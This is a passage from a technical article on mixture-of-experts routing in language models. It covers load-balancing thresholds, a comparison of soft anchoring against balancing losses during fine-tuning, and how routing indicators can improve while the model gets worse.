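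No published routing threshold appears to have been validated against harm to users. An operator could validate one for a single service by comparing its alarms with the paired outcome. Suppose R exceeds its threshold in 40 of 1,000 hours, the service exceeds its promised delay in 50, and both happen in 30. The alarm then catches 60% of the bad hours, and 75% of its warnings are correct. Repeating the comparison at other thresholds would show which one gives the best compromise between missed bad hours and false alarms.

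### Balance on unfamiliar data

Expert-load thresholds set during training can fail on new kinds of text. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes a model tested on mathematical text before it had trained on that text. A few experts received far more tokens than the others, but the loads became more even as the model trained on the mathematical text. The ordinary training log covered only the current data mixture, so it couldn't have given advance warning of the imbalance.

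Reflection AI used a relatively strong balancing loss within each sequence during pretraining to keep loads balanced on data unlike the pretraining mixture. Its figure of 1.04 comes from pretraining, so it doesn't show whether the loss worked on such data. Motif Technologies weakened both of its balancing methods tenfold for fine-tuning, then froze the router and offsets during reinforcement learning. This preserves the learned routing but doesn't balance loads on new text.

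These choices reflect a disagreement about whether loads on specialised text should be even. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 mathematics questions and answers. They compared training without balancing, with a balancing loss, and with "soft anchoring", which pulls the router towards its original choices without fixing them.

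For soft anchoring, they first ran the original model on every training example. Let $c_i$ be the average probability that its router gave expert i over the question, or separately over the answer, with extreme values limited. During training, they changed the router's scores to

$$z'_i = z_i + \beta\left(\log c_i - \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E}\log c_j\right)$$

where β sets the strength. If the averages for two experts are 0.04 and 0.01 and β is 1, the first gains 1.39 points on the second. A token can still select the second expert if its own scores favour that expert by more. The researchers removed the addition before testing.

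| Training method | Shift in expert loads (divergence) | Original experts still selected (%) | Similarity of expert groups | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.093 | 46.9 | 0.575 | 29.44 |
| Balancing loss reapplied | 0.082 | 42.0 | 0.554 | 31.91 |
| Soft anchoring | 0.089 | 48.5 | 0.631 | 45.77 |

Soft anchoring also averaged higher on tests outside mathematics, at 19.5%, compared with 15.7% without balancing and 15.0% with the loss. But those tests are weak evidence about knowledge. All three models scored 12% to 16% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they often seem not to have given a usable answer.

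Soft anchoring's advantage over training without balancing did not carry over to Qwen3-30B. After mathematics training, the average score on nine tests was 57.6% with soft anchoring, 57.0% without balancing and 54.9% with the balancing loss. The first two are too close to separate. After training on code, the model without balancing did best. More generally, reapplying the balancing loss never beat soft anchoring, which is a reason not to force even loads on a trained model merely to satisfy a load threshold.

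### When an indicator becomes a target

A load alarm would not have helped choose among the three Moonlight models, because the shift in expert loads was similar for all of them and the best model's shift fell between those of the two weaker ones. The similarity of expert groups looked more promising. Lee and colleagues grouped experts that the router often selected together, then compared the groups before and after training. A score of 1 means the groups were identical.

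They also tested training that enforces the original routing more strictly. In the strictest version, they shuffled the experts' identities in the recorded preferences and forced every token in a question or answer to use the same top experts. The group similarity was 0.642, compared with 0.631 for soft anchoring, even though the average over nine tests fell from 28.3% to 3.6%. The measure therefore did not detect a near-total loss of ability. The grouping method's randomness can easily produce a difference of 0.011, so the forced model didn't clearly preserve more of the original structure.

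A likely reason is that the forced routes applied only during training. They determined which experts ran, so training probably did little to change the router's own choices, while the experts learned from tokens that the router would not normally send them. The model with the highest similarity was the worst one, so a team selecting for similarity would have chosen it.

Other indicators can also improve without the system getting better. A router can close a gap between languages by sending all text to the same few experts, and an operator can lower the latency amplification ratio by making ordinary requests slower.

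Training on an indicator can still be useful if the team measures the outcome separately. When Kim and colleagues penalised safety routing drift during fine-tuning, models gave far fewer unsafe answers. But after such training, low drift on the penalised requests shows only that the penalty reduced drift there. The team has to measure refusals on harmful requests that the penalty did not cover to check whether the model is still safe.
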